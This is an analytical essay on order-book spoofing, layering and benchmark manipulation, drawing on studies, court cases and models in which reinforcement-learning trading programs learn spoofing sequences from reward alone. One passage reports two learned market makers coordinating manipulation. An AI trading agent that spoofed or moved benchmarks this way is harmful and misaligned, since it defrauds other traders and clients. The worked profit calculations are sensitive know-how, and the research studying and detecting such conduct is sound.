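Layering is spoofing with several orders spread over different prices on one side of the book. Suppose 300 shares wait at each of the five best prices on both sides, except for 400 at the best selling price, and the trader posts a 300-share bid at each of the five buying prices instead of one bid for 1,500. There are now 600 shares to buy and 400 to sell at the best prices, an imbalance of 0.20, which Cartea and colleagues would still class as neutral. Across all five prices, there are 3,000 to buy and 1,600 to sell, an imbalance of 0.30, up from −0.03 before the bids.

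Layering affects traders who watch the depth of the book as much as a single large bid would, but it has less effect on those who watch only the top. It is less risky for the trader placing the bids, because only one of the five is at the best price and the other four can trade only if the price falls. Five bids of ordinary size also attract less attention than one bid five times as large.

Traders at the US bank JPMorgan spoofed the market for Treasury bond futures, which are contracts to buy or sell government bonds at a set price on a later date, on July 20, 2009. Wageningen University & Research's *JPMorgan and the spoof of July 20th, 2009* reconstructs the episode. The bank wanted to sell 100 contracts at 116.172 when the market price was 116.141. Its traders posted six bids for 300 contracts each, starting at the sixth-best price and working up to the best. They cancelled all six once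 the 100 contracts had sold, within 8.7 seconds of placing the first. The bank received $3,743.50 more than it otherwise would have.

Fabre and Challet (2025), in *Learning the Spoofability of Limit Order Books With Interpretable Probabilistic Neural Networks*, trained a neural network to predict price moves on a cryptocurrency exchange from the size of new limit orders and their distance from the best prices. They applied it to every limit order submitted between December 4 and 7, 2024, and found that 31% of the large ones could have spoofed the market, though most of those may have been honest. Because the network learned from ordinary trading, it predicts what tends to follow a large order, which may differ from what an order placed to mislead would cause.

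### Whether planted orders cause the reaction

The 12-second estimate has the same weakness. If the same news brings both the bids and the buyers, a planted bid without that news would have no effect.

One reason to doubt that explanation is that many trading programs use the imbalance directly as an input. Cartea and colleagues cite a survey by the Dutch markets regulator, which found that the country's algorithmic trading firms use programs with between 100 and 1,000 inputs, and that volume imbalance is one of the most important. A planted bid changes that input exactly as an honest bid of the same size would, though the other inputs may sometimes reveal the difference.

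Lee, Eom and Park (2013), in *Microstructure-based manipulation*, studied the complete orders and trades of the Korea Exchange, with each account identified. They found that some investors placed orders that had little chance of trading but made the book look heavily imbalanced because of the exchange's rules on what it disclosed about waiting orders. These investors earned substantial extra profits. They favored smaller, more volatile companies with less transparent managers, and placed about half of their spoofing orders alongside day trading. Spoofing orders became much rarer after the exchange changed its disclosure rule.

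That drop is the most useful part of the evidence. If the spoofers had made money only by predicting prices well, a change in what other people could see would have given them little reason to stop. The drop isn't conclusive, since the new rule may also have made them fear that the exchange was watching.

Brogaard, Li and Yang (2023), in *Does High Frequency Market Manipulation Harm Market Quality?*, examined 127 stocks in Canada from May 2010 to July 2011, using data that tracked each trader by a code. They could not observe intent, so they looked for a pattern. A trader posts an order, then within a second posts a larger one on the opposite side at a better price than the current best, and cancels the larger order within a second of the smaller one trading or being withdrawn. The trader must also not have traded in the direction of the larger order during that second. The average stock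 had 128 such orders a day, but the smaller order traded in only 5 cases.

The suspected spoof orders that Brogaard and colleagues study improve on the best price, so they can move the price as well as shorten a trader's wait. In their example, the best bid is 99 dollars, the best ask is 100, and a trader wants to buy at 98.75. The trader places a large sell order between 99 and 100, which makes other traders lower their prices. Someone then sells to the trader at 98.75, and the trader cancels the sell order.

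Brogaard and colleagues used announcements of manipulation cases by the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to isolate the effects of spoofing. In the five days after an announcement, spoofing fell in Canadian stocks also listed in the US, compared with stocks listed only in Canada, where spoofers faced no threat from US law. From this difference, they estimated that a one-standard-deviation increase in spoofing makes prices 12% more volatile from minute to minute and raises the effective spread, a measure of what traders actually pay to trade, by 65%.

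These effects are large, but part of them may have come from discouraging other schemes, since the announcements concerned manipulation in general. The study also measures the quality of a whole day's trading rather than reactions to particular orders. Together with the Korean evidence, it is good evidence that planted orders change what other traders do, but neither study shows how large the effect of a single order is.

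### Which traders fall for a spoof

A simulation can run the same market twice, changing only whether someone spoofs. Wang and Wellman (2017) did this in *Spoofing the Limit Order Book*, using markets of 28 or 65 simulated traders of two kinds.

Some of the traders ignore the order book, so a planted order can't change the prices they choose. Each bases its price on a rough estimate of what the asset is worth, a private reason for wanting to hold it or not, and a random profit margin.

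The others use the book to estimate how likely an order is to trade at each price, and choose the price with the highest expected gain. For a bid, the estimate is:

chance of trading = evidence for / (evidence for + evidence against)

For example, recent bids at 99 or less that traded and offers to sell at 99 or less are evidence that a bid at 99 will trade. Bids at 99 or more that did not trade are evidence against it.

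Suppose a trader values a unit at 110, and the record contains six pieces of evidence that a bid at 99 would trade and four that it wouldn't. The chance of trading is 60%, so the expected gain is 11 × 0.6 = 6.6. For a bid at 101, the record is seven for and three against, so the expected gain is 9 × 0.7 = 6.3, and the trader bids 99 instead.

Now a spoofer posts a bid for 200 units at 100 that stays in the book without trading. These traders treat bids that have not traded as rejected (Gu, Wang and colleagues, 2024, *The Effect of Liquidity on the Spoofability of Financial Markets*). If the new bid counts in full, it adds 200 units of evidence that a bid at 99 would fail, but none that a bid at 101 would. The trader's estimated chance of trading at 99 falls to 6 / 210, or about 3%, and the expected gain falls to 0.3, so the trader bids 101 instead.

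The trader never considers why someone would want 200 units. The calculation goes wrong because an unfilled bid normally means its price is too low, but this one goes unfilled because the spoofer keeps moving it to stay one price step behind the best bid.

Wang and Wellman ran 20,000 pairs of markets for each setting. The same traders arrived at the same times with the same information in both markets of a pair, so only the spoof could account for any difference. In every setting where some traders read the order book, average prices rose after the spoofer arrived. The effect faded where most traders ignored the book but grew over time where most read it, because those traders treated one another's higher bids as evidence.

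Traders who ignored the order book gained on average, since they could sell to traders who were overpaying, but those who read it lost more than the others gained. The spoofer benefited modestly. Buying cheaply and selling later earned an average of 201.8 without a spoof and 206.1 with one in the smaller markets, and 46.3 and 50.5 in the larger ones.

Wang and Wellman then let the traders choose their strategies again, knowing that a spoofer was present. Fewer of them read the order book, but in most settings some still did, because they gained more from the information in honest orders than they lost to the spoof. This supports the idea that manipulation weakens traders' reactions to orders without eliminating them. Real traders, though, have more options than the eleven strategies in the simulation. Wang and Wellman's early tests suggest that a trader who gives more weight to recent orders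 would be harder to mislead. The simulated spoofer also reacted unrealistically fast, so its planted bid could never trade.

### Why liquidity matters

Gu and colleagues added a market maker to a similar market and varied how closely its orders clustered around the asset's value. The market was more liquid when the orders clustered more closely. The spoofer repeatedly posted a bid for 200 units together with an offer to sell one. In one version, it used reinforcement learning to choose the price of the one-unit offer. The spoof itself was built in, so the experiment doesn't test whether a program would come up with spoofing on its own.

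Spoofing earned much less and did less damage to other traders in the most liquid markets. The best price for the spoofer's genuine offer was 10 price steps above the asset's estimated value in the most liquid market and 140 steps above it in the least liquid.

Gu and colleagues find that a market maker's low-priced offers weaken spoofing in two ways. Traders who read the order book take these offers as evidence that low bids can trade, which partly cancels the effect of the spoofer's planted bid. The offers also compete with the spoofer's own offer. When misled traders raise their bids, they buy from the market maker first unless the spoofer charges less. Speed helps a spoofer more in liquid markets. A spoofer that updated its orders about three times as often earned 34.5% more in the most liquid market but only 12.6% more in the least liquid one.

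Actual markets don't show such a simple pattern. Brogaard and colleagues found that attempted spoofing made up a larger share of orders in stocks with moderate trading volume than in stocks with high or low volume. A spoofer needs enough other traders to react to its orders, and an order book thin enough for those orders to unbalance. But when they measured liquidity by the effective spread, spoofing was generally more common in stocks that were more expensive to trade.

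### Coscia, Sarao and JPMorgan

Prosecuted cases are further evidence that traders react to orders in regular ways, the first premise of the argument for manipulation without understanding. Some people profited from those reactions for years. The cases don't support the third premise, that a program can find the profitable actions from states, actions and rewards alone, because in each case a person had planned the effect on other traders.

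Michael Coscia, an American commodities trader, was the first person convicted under the ban on spoofing that Congress passed in 2010. For about ten weeks in 2011, he used two programs called Flash Trader and Quote Trader. According to The National Law Review, they placed a small order on one side of the market, then a series of large orders on the other side at prices increasingly close to the small order's price. Midpage, a legal research service, reports that the programs placed more than 450,000 large orders and that Coscia made a profit of about $1.4 million.

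The FCA fined Coscia £597,993 for the same conduct on a London exchange. In the US, a jury convicted him of spoofing and commodities fraud, and the court sentenced him to three years in prison. A federal appeals court upheld the conviction in August 2017 in *USA v. Michael Coscia*, with Judge Ripple writing the opinion.

The programs cancelled the large orders within milliseconds, once a set time had passed, part of a large order had traded, or the small order had traded. None of these rules requires a forecast of what anyone else will do. Coscia made that forecast himself, and his programmer testified that he had asked for something that would act "like a decoy" and "pump the market", according to Davis Polk's *Spoofing Rule Governing Commodities Trading Survives Constitutional Vagueness Challenge*.

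In the Flash Crash of May 6, 2010, US stock indexes collapsed and rebounded within minutes, temporarily wiping out about a trillion dollars of value. In April 2015, the US Department of Justice charged Navinder Singh Sarao, an independent trader in London, with 22 criminal counts, including fraud and market manipulation. Wang and Wellman recount that before the crash he had allegedly used an automated program to place about $200 million worth of orders betting that the market would fall, and had replaced or modified them 19,000 times before cancelling them. Gu and colleagues put his profit at $40 million. He pleaded guilty to wire fraud and spoofing in November 2016, and in January 2020 a judge in Chicago sentenced him to a year of home confinement.

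Whether he helped cause the crash is still disputed. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates US futures markets, concluded that his orders were responsible for significant imbalances in the order book, a narrower claim than that they caused the crash. In their joint report in 2010, the CFTC and the SEC had pointed to a mutual fund's automated sale of futures worth about $4.1 billion. Wang and Wellman also cite a 2016 analysis by Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin that casts doubt on Sarao's causal role. His orders may well have made a fragile market somewhat more fragile, but nobody can test what would have happened without them.

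The dispute matters little to the question of understanding. Sarao's program kept replacing sell orders that he did not want filled, but Sarao, not the program, expected other traders to take them as a sign of falling prices.

The JPMorgan case was far larger. In September 2020, the bank admitted wrongdoing and agreed to pay $920.2 million, made up of $311.7 million in restitution, $172.0 million in surrendered profits and a $436.4 million penalty (CFTC, 2020). From at least 2008 to 2016, its traders had placed hundreds of thousands of spoof orders in futures on precious metals and US government debt. The heads of both trading desks took part. The bank also entered a deferred prosecution agreement with the Department of Justice for wire fraud. Schoenberg and Robinson (2020), in *JP Morgan will pay record settlement to resolve 'spoofing' case*, report that 15 traders caused other market participants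 to lose more than $300 million.

Here people did the spoofing themselves, and their targets were largely programs. Christian Trunz, a former JPMorgan precious metals trader, described it as "man versus machine" in testimony reported by Fortune (2022). He said the desk used its false orders "to bring out a reaction from those algorithms". To do that, the traders needed to know only that a rival's program would buy when a large volume of bids appeared, not what the rival believed or wanted. That knowledge is a trader model, one of the four grades of understanding. The JPMorgan traders also knew exactly what they were doing and why, but a person can spoof with a trader model alone.

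## How a learning program can arrive at spoofing unprompted

Coscia, Sarao and the JPMorgan traders all planned their spoofs. A learning program could arrive at the same sequence of orders without a plan if training rewards it for making other traders react and it can learn which actions are profitable from states, actions and rewards alone. These two conditions are the second and third premises of the argument for manipulation without understanding.

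### A spoof in two steps

This example uses invented numbers. A program has two periods in which to sell one share, and the order book starts neutral. In each period, the program can either offer the share at the best ask or post a large bid. Unfilled orders expire at the end of the period. Selling the share earns 1 tick, the smallest price step. An offer fills with probability 0.2 when the book is neutral and 0.6 when it is buy-heavy. A large bid in the first period makes the book buy-heavy in the second, but it has a 0.1 chance of filling, which costs 1 tick. The discount factor is 0.95.

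Two plans are worth comparing:

- offer the share in both periods: 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.95 × 0.2 = 0.352 ticks
- post the large bid, then offer the share: −0.1 × 1 + 0.95 × 0.6 = 0.47 ticks

The 0.8 in the first line is the chance that the first offer doesn't fill. The second plan is a spoof, and it is worth a third more than honest selling. If the chance of an accidental fill rises to 0.3, the spoof is worth only 0.27 ticks, which is less than honest selling. The two plans are worth the same when that chance is about 0.22.

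The result also depends on how heavily the program weights later rewards. A program that counts only the next reward compares 0.2 for the offer with −0.1 for the bid, so it never spoofs. Spoofing is the better choice only if the discount factor is above about 0.68.

A Q-learning program learns by trial and error instead of doing these sums. Suppose all its entries start at zero and its learning rate is 0.1. The first time it tries the large bid, it probably earns nothing, so the bid's entry stays at zero. It then offers the share into the buy-heavy book and sells it, which raises the entry for selling in a buy-heavy book to 0.1. The next time it posts the bid without an accidental fill, the bid's entry rises to 0.1 × 0.95 × 0.1 = 0.0095. After many repetitions, the entry for the bid settles near 0.47 and the entry for offering the share first near 0.35.

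The program can learn the two steps separately. Order books often become buy-heavy for ordinary reasons, so it can learn from honest trading that offers sell quickly at such times. It then only has to try a large bid often enough for the bid's entry to reflect what usually follows.

### The market maker's problem

Cartea, Chang and García-Arenas turned this idea into a full model, first released in November 2023. The latest version is part of García Arenas's doctoral thesis (2025), *Information-based models in centralised and decentralised exchanges*. The researchers work out a market maker's best strategy, rather than training a particular program, and ask when that strategy includes manipulation. Their result therefore applies to any program that learns the best strategy.

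The market maker's state has two parts: its inventory, which is negative if it owes shares, and whether the book is buy-heavy, neutral or sell-heavy. At each step, it chooses one of seven actions:

- a limit order to buy or to sell one unit at the best price
- a large limit order to buy or to sell at the best price
- a market order to buy or to sell one unit
- nothing

Limit orders expire before the next step if they have not traded. None of the seven actions is manipulative by itself.

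The reward after each step is

reward = change in wealth − aversion × (units held)²

where aversion is a number that sets how much the market maker dislikes holding inventory. The market maker maximizes the expected total of these rewards, counting later ones for less. When one of its limit orders fills, it gains half the spread, and when it uses a market order it pays half the spread. The asset's value is equally likely to rise or fall by a tick, so holding shares brings risk but no expected profit, and the best inventory is zero. Because the penalty grows with the square of the inventory, accidentally buying one more unit adds three times the aversion parameter to the penalty for a market maker that holds one unit, and nine times for one that holds four.

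In the model, at most one unit of a large order can trade, so a large order has the same immediate expected reward as a small one. But a large bid will probably make the book buy-heavy at the next step, and a large offer will probably make it sell-heavy. Other traders' delayed response then affects the market maker's next order, which allows one action to set up another.

García Arenas defines manipulation as a sequence of actions. A market maker that holds shares, and so wants to sell, posts a large bid that makes the book buy-heavy, and then posts a limit order to sell. A market maker that owes shares does the reverse. The program's designer specifies only the individual actions and the reward, and the program learns the sequence if it earns more than the alternatives.

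### When the best strategy manipulates

As a market maker that holds shares becomes more averse to inventory, its best action changes from a small bid to a large bid, then to a large offer, a small offer and finally a market order to sell. In a particular market, some of these actions may never be best. The manipulative sequence starts when aversion is in the range where a large bid is best, so the market maker must be able to tolerate the risk of buying more shares.

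García Arenas proves that such a range exists if the market meets four conditions:

1. In a buy-heavy book, offers fill more often than bids.
2. In a sell-heavy book, bids fill more often than offers.
3. A large order makes the book more likely to tilt the intended way, and less likely to end up in either of the other two states.
4. Offers in a buy-heavy book fill about as often as bids in a sell-heavy book.

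The proof also assumes that offers fill more often, and bids less often, as the book moves from sell-heavy to buy-heavy. The conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so manipulation can still be the best strategy when some of them fail.

Under the first condition, once the book is buy-heavy, a market maker that holds shares always does better by trying to sell than by posting another bid. This explains the second half of the sequence. The first half, posting a bid, is worthwhile if moving to a buy-heavy book is worth more than the lost chance to sell now and the risk of holding a larger inventory.

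A market maker that is averse enough to inventory will never manipulate, because an accidental fill would cost too much. García Arenas derives an upper limit for manipulation that is proportional to the spread and falls as inventory grows, so manipulation is never profitable at a spread of zero. A narrow spread discourages manipulation because the market maker gains little by waiting for a limit order to fill and might as well sell at once with a market order.

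### Two ways the large order pays

Suppose a market maker holds two shares and the book is sell-heavy, so its offers rarely fill. It posts a large bid. If nobody sells to it, the book probably turns buy-heavy and the market maker can sell its shares sooner. If somebody sells to it, the market maker has bought a share at the bid and has a better chance of reselling it at the ask, which would earn the whole spread.

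In the first version of the model, both cases counted as spoofing. In slides for a talk, *Spoofing and Manipulating Order Books with Learning Algorithms*, Cartea, Chang and García-Arenas (2024) reserved the word for cases in which the market maker is better off if the large order doesn't fill. They classed the rest as manipulation for a round-trip trade, meaning a purchase followed by a sale or the reverse. One can tell the two apart by comparing the expected rewards with and without a fill, so the distinction doesn't require the program to have intentions.

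A market maker that tolerates inventory tends to profit when its order is filled, while a more cautious one would lose. Cartea and colleagues calculated that, with five seconds between decisions, manipulation in Amazon shares was profitable only when the market maker would gain from a fill. In Cisco shares, it was profitable both when a fill would bring a gain and when it would bring a loss, depending on the market maker's aversion to inventory.

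García Arenas argues that posting a large bid is more than ordinary market making, even if the market maker would accept a fill, because a small bid would have earned the same immediate reward. In that case, the only reason to post a large one is its effect on the book. The extra size therefore fails the test of whether an order would still be worth posting if nobody reacted to it, though the bid itself passes.

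### The test on Nasdaq

García Arenas checked the conditions with Nasdaq order books from April 2023 for Apple, Amazon, Cisco, Intel, Microsoft and Tesla, the source of the arrival rates used earlier. The test estimates how often limit orders fill by placing imaginary one-share orders at the back of the queue and checking whether they would have traded. For Apple, these are the chances within one second:

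| Order | Sell-heavy book | Neutral book | Buy-heavy book |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offer at the best ask | 10.5% | 12.9% | 19.1% |
| Bid at the best bid | 22.0% | 15.0% | 11.8% |

Apple meets the first two conditions, since 19.1% is more than 11.8% and 22.0% is more than 10.5%. The other five stocks also meet them, whether the program decides every five seconds, every second or every half-second. The fourth condition holds in all 18 cases except Microsoft at half a second.

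The third condition is harder to check, because the data don't show how often a large planted order would tilt the book. García Arenas calculated how often it would have to do so for the condition to hold. For most of the stocks, the minimum is between 50% and 80% of the time, depending on the stock. For Cisco and Intel, it is 80% to 96%.

The order size needed to make the book buy-heavy also varies a lot between stocks. If the queues at the two best prices are equally long, a bid has to be larger than the queue it joins. At the average queue lengths in the data, that takes about 115 shares in Microsoft, 580 in Apple and 3,400 in Intel.

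Putting real fill rates into the two-step example shows which of the two motives they support. With Cisco's half-second figures, an offer fills 0.60% of the time in a neutral book and 1.98% in a buy-heavy one, and a bid fills 0.64% of the time in a neutral book. At these rates, the spoof is worth 0.0124 ticks, slightly more than the 0.0117 from honest selling. With Apple's one-second figures, the spoof is worth 0.03 ticks, far less than the 0.24 from honest selling.

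Manipulation can still be profitable in Apple shares because the model counts a filled bid as a gain of half the spread, less the cost of the extra inventory, rather than a loss of one tick. Ignoring that cost, a small bid followed by an offer is worth 0.150 + 0.95 × 0.129 = 0.27 half-spreads if the book stays neutral. If a large bid reliably tilts the book, the reaction of other traders alone raises the value of the sequence to 0.150 + 0.95 × 0.191 = 0.33 half-spreads.

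In the model, the price is as likely to rise as to fall after someone sells to the market maker, which probably makes the round-trip motive look stronger than it is. In Glosten and Milgrom's model, the dealer loses money to customers who know more. Someone who sells into a large bid may have bad news, and the market maker would then hold shares that are about to lose value. The Nasdaq data therefore show that the incentive to manipulate could exist in all six stocks, but not that it would remain once these losses are counted.

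García Arenas also tried several changes to the model, including a fixed end to trading, a price trend, orders at three different prices and large orders that can trade two units. Manipulation remained profitable for some market makers in each version. When trading had a fixed end, market makers manipulated mostly when their inventories were close to zero, where an accidental fill costs least.

### Two learning market makers

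With two market makers, large orders on opposite sides of the book can cancel each other out. Cartea and colleagues paired two market makers, one ten times as averse to inventory as the other. Neither could observe the other's inventory. In one version, each found its best strategy alone and then stopped learning. In the other, both started from those strategies and kept adjusting them by Q-learning while trading in the same market.

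The table shows the average number of manipulative sequences in 50 steps, with a decision every half-second and both market makers starting with four units:

| Stock | Learning | More averse market maker | More tolerant market maker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Separately | 16.2 | 18.3 |
| Amazon | Together | 1.2 | 15.2 |
| Cisco | Separately | 9.4 | 8.7 |
| Cisco | Together | 0.0 | 14.9 |

After the two market makers learned together, the more averse one almost stopped posting manipulative orders of its own. Cartea and colleagues interpret this as coordination, in which one market maker tilts the book and the other takes advantage of it. When both started with no inventory, each kept manipulating often, averaging 21.3 and 32.1 sequences in Amazon stock. The two programs had no way to communicate, and neither contained a representation of the other.

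Cartea and colleagues also compare these results with those of a market maker trading alone, but that comparison is less reliable. They report 14.5 in one column and 17.4 in another for the same set-up, in which the more averse market maker trades alone in Amazon with four units. The numbers may be in the wrong columns. The comparison between separate and joint learning doesn't have this problem.

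The experiment shows that manipulation can persist through further learning, and that two programs can adapt to each other's manipulation without an agreement. It doesn't show Q-learning discovering manipulation on its own, because both programs began with strategies that already included it.

### Earlier and later demonstrations

Before this model, Martínez-Miranda, McBurney and Howard had used reinforcement learning in *Learning Unfair Trading* (2015) to train a simulated trader that could choose between honest orders and manipulative ones, such as spoofing and pinging (sending orders to find hidden ones). According to *On Detecting Spoofing Strategies in High Frequency Trading* (2020), the trader always spoofed or pinged to maximize its growth, unless the market imposed extra costs or fines. But the manipulative actions were already in the model, as Tsaknaki, Macrì and Lillo (2026) point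 out in *Can Reinforcement Learning Efficiently Discover Price Manipulation?*, so the program learned when to use them but not how to put them together.

Takanobu Mizuta's 2020 study used a genetic algorithm, which tries many strategies, keeps the most successful and varies them at random. In an artificial market with trend-following traders, the algorithm arrived at a pump-and-dump pattern, buying to push the price up and then selling to the traders who followed. This pattern manipulates the price through real trades, so it doesn't show that a program can discover spoofing. In later work on a spoofing recognizer, David Byrd reported that a profit-maximizing program did discover spoofing in a simulated market.

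Tsaknaki and colleagues tested whether a program can learn to exploit price impact without a formula for it. Their program used neural networks, and its only inputs were its inventory, the time and the price. In their simulated market, doubling the size of a trade less than doubled its effect on the price. After 500 practice rounds, the program bought in each of the first 20 steps and sold everything in the last one. It made a small but statistically significant profit when prices were calm or moderately volatile. At the highest volatility, a level taken from real Microsoft prices, neither it nor any other method made a significant profit.

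The learning program had an advantage when data were scarce. A rival method started with the correct formula for price impact and estimated its parameters from 500 simulated orders. Those estimates were poor, so the method lost money on average at every level of volatility. A program that learns only from rewards can therefore do better than one that uses a market model with inaccurate parameters.

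However, this is weaker evidence of discovery than it first appears. The reward that Tsaknaki and colleagues used was not simply trading profit, because part of it directly favored buying at each step. When they reversed the sign of that part, the program learned to sell first instead. Both directions are equally profitable in their market, so the program ended up with a profitable scheme either way, but the reward formula had pushed it toward one direction.

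More recent programs have much more freedom in how they place orders. In *Multi-Level Market Making with Reinforcement Learning*, Cheridito and Weiss (2026) trained a market maker that chooses the sizes of its orders at several prices. Some of the simulated traders it faces respond to the current volume imbalance, and others to an average weighted toward recent values. Although designed for market making, the program can place the kinds of orders that layering requires, and some of the traders would react to them. A brief large order would have less effect on the traders who use the average.

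### How much the model takes for granted

The model's designers chose states and actions that let the program observe the imbalance and place large orders that expire quickly. These choices don't show that they built the spoof in, because a programmer who wanted a competent market maker would probably include both for ordinary reasons. Programs at Dutch trading firms already use the imbalance as an important input, and order size is a basic trading decision.

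A more serious problem is the limit on how much of a large order can trade. A single seller could fill hundreds of shares of a real 580-share bid and leave the market maker with far more inventory than it wanted. In the two-step example, the spoof is no longer profitable if an accidental fill costs more than about 2.2 ticks. García Arenas's version with two units is more realistic, but two units is still a small part of a large order.

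The model also holds the market's reaction fixed. Its fill rates come from a month of ordinary trading, but other traders may respond less to large orders if many of those orders are manipulative. In the example, the spoof stops being profitable if the chance of selling in a buy-heavy book falls from 0.6 to below about 0.48. García Arenas accepts that traders may adapt and that the market may or may not settle down, but notes that one can retest the conditions with new fill rates. Wang and Wellman's simulations suggest that the opportunity would shrink but not disappear.

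Nobody is known to have caught a learning program that came up with spoofing on its own in a live market. This is evidence that such spoofing is not already common, but weaker evidence that it couldn't happen, because large regulated firms mostly don't let AI decide trades on its own, and order records don't show how a program came to place the orders.

Practicing on recorded order books may also keep a program from learning to spoof, because the other traders' orders can't change in response to its bids. A large bid then doesn't speed up a sale, so training doesn't reward the program for posting it. The second premise therefore requires a training environment that includes other traders' reactions, such as a live market or a simulator that reproduces them.

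### What the program has to know

In the model, Q-learning needs only the lowest of the four grades of understanding, "reward only". If inventory can range from −5 to 5, the program's table has 213 entries, none of which describes another trader. If the program explores on one turn in twenty and decides every half-second, it will try a large bid at random about once every 70 seconds.

Cartea and colleagues calculated the best strategy directly, using estimates of how often orders fill and how the order book changes. A program that does the same has a market model, the second grade, but no information about why other traders respond.

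The third premise therefore holds in this model, since states, actions and rewards are enough to find the sequence.

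## Momentum ignition and benchmark trades: moving a price with real trades

A spoofer cancels most of its orders, and the cancellations leave a record. Two other schemes use real trades. Benchmark manipulation means trading, often at a loss, to move a reference price that determines the payout of a larger position. Momentum ignition means trading to start a price move that others will follow, then profiting from their trades.

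Momentum ignition works only if other traders follow the price move, so it bears directly on whether a program without a model of minds can change what people do. Benchmark manipulation does not, because it needs only price impact and would work even if no other trader responded.

### A loss on the trades and a gain on the position

A benchmark is a published price or rate that contracts refer to, such as a share's closing price, a stock index or a daily exchange rate. Suppose a share trades at $100 and a trader holds contracts that pay out based on the closing price of 100,000 shares, so each extra cent on the closing price earns the trader $1,000. Suppose also that every 1,000 shares the trader buys raise the price by 5 cents, and that this effect wears off overnight.

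Just before the close, the trader buys 10,000 shares. The price climbs to $100.50, and the trader pays $100.25 on average. By the next morning the price is back at $100. Selling the shares pushes it down to $99.50, and the trader receives $99.75 on average.

- loss on the shares: 10,000 × (100.25 − 99.75) = $5,000
- gain on the contracts: 100,000 × 0.50 = $50,000
- profit: $45,000

If λ is the price impact of one share, q the number of shares bought and H the number of shares the contracts cover, then

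profit = λ × q × (H − q)

The scheme is profitable whenever the linked position is larger than the trade, and the profit is greatest when the trade is half the size of the position. Here, buying 50,000 shares would yield a profit of $125,000. A more liquid market, with a smaller λ, reduces the profit but never turns it into a loss. Fees, the spread, and other traders selling into the rise can cause a loss.

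Zhang (2019) points out that the contracts settled on a benchmark often far exceed the trades used to calculate it.

The purchases raise the price by using up the offers waiting in the book, as the market order for 400 shares did in the earlier order book example. In practice, market makers may also raise their prices in case the buyer knows something, which makes λ larger, but the scheme works even if nobody infers anything from the purchases. The people on the other side of the contracts lose money without having done anything differently.

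These purchases pass the test of whether an order would still be worth posting if nobody reacted to it, which is a problem for that test. A better test for benchmark trades is whether they would be worth making without the linked position. The manipulator still profits from having an order treated as ordinary when it isn't, but by a formula in a contract rather than by a trader.

### When the client's order is the linked position

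A trader can have this incentive without a separate bet. Clients often ask a bank in advance to sell them currency at the fix, a benchmark exchange rate set at a fixed time of day. The bank has to buy that currency itself, and it makes more money the further the fix is above the price it paid.

Suppose a bank has agreed to sell a client 100 million euros at the 4 p.m. rate. The euro trades at $1.1000, and every 10 million euros the bank buys raises the rate by $0.0001. If the bank buys all the euros just before 4 p.m., it pays $1.1005 on average, the rate rises to $1.1010, and the bank earns $50,000. If it instead buys half in the morning, and the effect of those purchases fades by the afternoon, they no longer raise the rate the client pays. The bank then pays $1.10025 on average, the 4 p.m. rate is $1.1005, and the bank earns $25,000.

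Traders call the late rush "banging the close", and it featured in the scandals over the 4 p.m. currency fix. *Banging the close* (Saakvitne, 2016) shows that the practice arises naturally as a solution to the problem of how best to spread a large order over time, known as optimal execution. So a bank could make the ordinary request that an optimizer fill clients' orders as cheaply as possible relative to the fix, and get a program that bangs the close.

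A bank may also have an innocent reason to buy late. Buying in the morning loses the bank money if the rate falls before 4 p.m., while buying at the fix carries little risk. A bank avoiding that risk would therefore make much the same trades as one trying to move the rate.

### Athena Capital Research

In October 2014 the SEC brought what it called the first market manipulation case against a high-frequency trading firm. Athena Capital Research, a small New York firm, had traded heavily in the last two seconds of almost every trading day from June to December 2009. The SEC said the firm had manipulated the closing prices of thousands of Nasdaq stocks.

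Nasdaq sets its closing prices in an auction. Shortly before the auction, it announces whether there are more buy orders or sell orders. When there were more buy orders, Athena placed an order to sell at the closing price, whatever that was. It then had to buy the shares, and it bought many of them in the final seconds, which pushed up the price at which it was about to sell. Athena was in the same position as the bank with a fix order, and the buyers in the auction were in the position of the bank's clients.

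Athena's program, code-named Gravy, accounted for more than 70% of Nasdaq trading in the affected shares during those seconds. The firm paid a $1 million penalty without admitting or denying the findings. Its employees knew what the program did to prices and wrote in internal emails about "owning the game", so this was not a case of emergent manipulation. But the program needed only the announced imbalance, a clock and a target quantity. If a learning program had the same inputs and were rewarded for the gap between the closing price and its average cost, the reward would favor the same timing.

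### Jane Street in India

The Securities and Exchange Board of India (SEBI) made a much larger allegation on July 3, 2025. In an interim order, it barred the New York trading firm Jane Street from Indian securities markets and told it to hand over 48.4 billion rupees (about $570 million) in alleged unlawful gains.

SEBI's main example is January 17, 2024, when options on Bank Nifty, an index of Indian bank shares, expired. In the morning, Jane Street bought about 43.7 billion rupees' worth of the index's shares and related futures. At the same time, it built an options position that would gain if the index fell, equivalent to betting against 321 billion rupees' worth of shares. Later that day, it sold the shares and futures. It lost 0.62 billion rupees on those and made 7.35 billion on the options, a net profit of about 6.7 billion rupees, or roughly $80 million.

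In SEBI's account, the morning purchases held up the index, so other traders paid too much for options that gain when it rises and charged too little for options that gain when it falls. This goes beyond benchmark manipulation because the alleged profit depended partly on the prices other traders agreed to. SEBI also described days of simpler benchmark manipulation, when Jane Street traded heavily late in the session to move the index's closing level in favor of options it already held.

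Jane Street rejected the accusation and called its trading basic index arbitrage. It said the options implied a higher index level than the shares did, so it sold the index through options and bought the shares. This kind of arbitrage brings the two prices together, which makes both more accurate.

The main weakness in that defense is the mismatch in position sizes. Someone who is only closing a gap between two prices would normally buy about as much of one as they sell of the other, but SEBI put the options position at more than seven times the position in shares and futures. The profit formula predicts such a mismatch for a manipulator, but a firm that combined some arbitrage with a large bet against bank shares would have one too. Bank shares did fall that day, partly because HDFC Bank, the largest company in the index, had published disappointing results, so Jane Street would have made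 some of the 7.35 billion rupees whatever it did in the morning.

Jane Street deposited the money in July 2025, and SEBI then let the firm return to the market. In September 2025 Jane Street appealed to the Securities Appellate Tribunal, arguing that SEBI was withholding documents the firm needed for its defense. The findings in the July 2025 order are preliminary.

Disputes like this are hard to settle from trading records. According to Cornerstone Research's *A Contextual Approach to Benchmark Manipulation Claims*, hedging, index rebalancing and the duty to get clients a good price often produce exactly the same patterns as manipulation. Cornerstone supplies expert witnesses for such cases, so it benefits professionally when they are complex, but the example of the bank with the fix order shows that the problem is real.

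### A program that learned to move a benchmark

People designed the strategies in both cases. *Learning to Manipulate a Financial Benchmark* (Shearer and Rauterberg, 2022) tested whether a program could learn such a strategy. The experiment grew out of *An Agent-Based Model of Financial Benchmark Manipulation* (Shearer, Rauterberg and Wellman) and also appears in *The Coming Failure of Manipulation Law?* (Barr, Rauterberg, Shearer and Wellman), a paper on the legal consequences.

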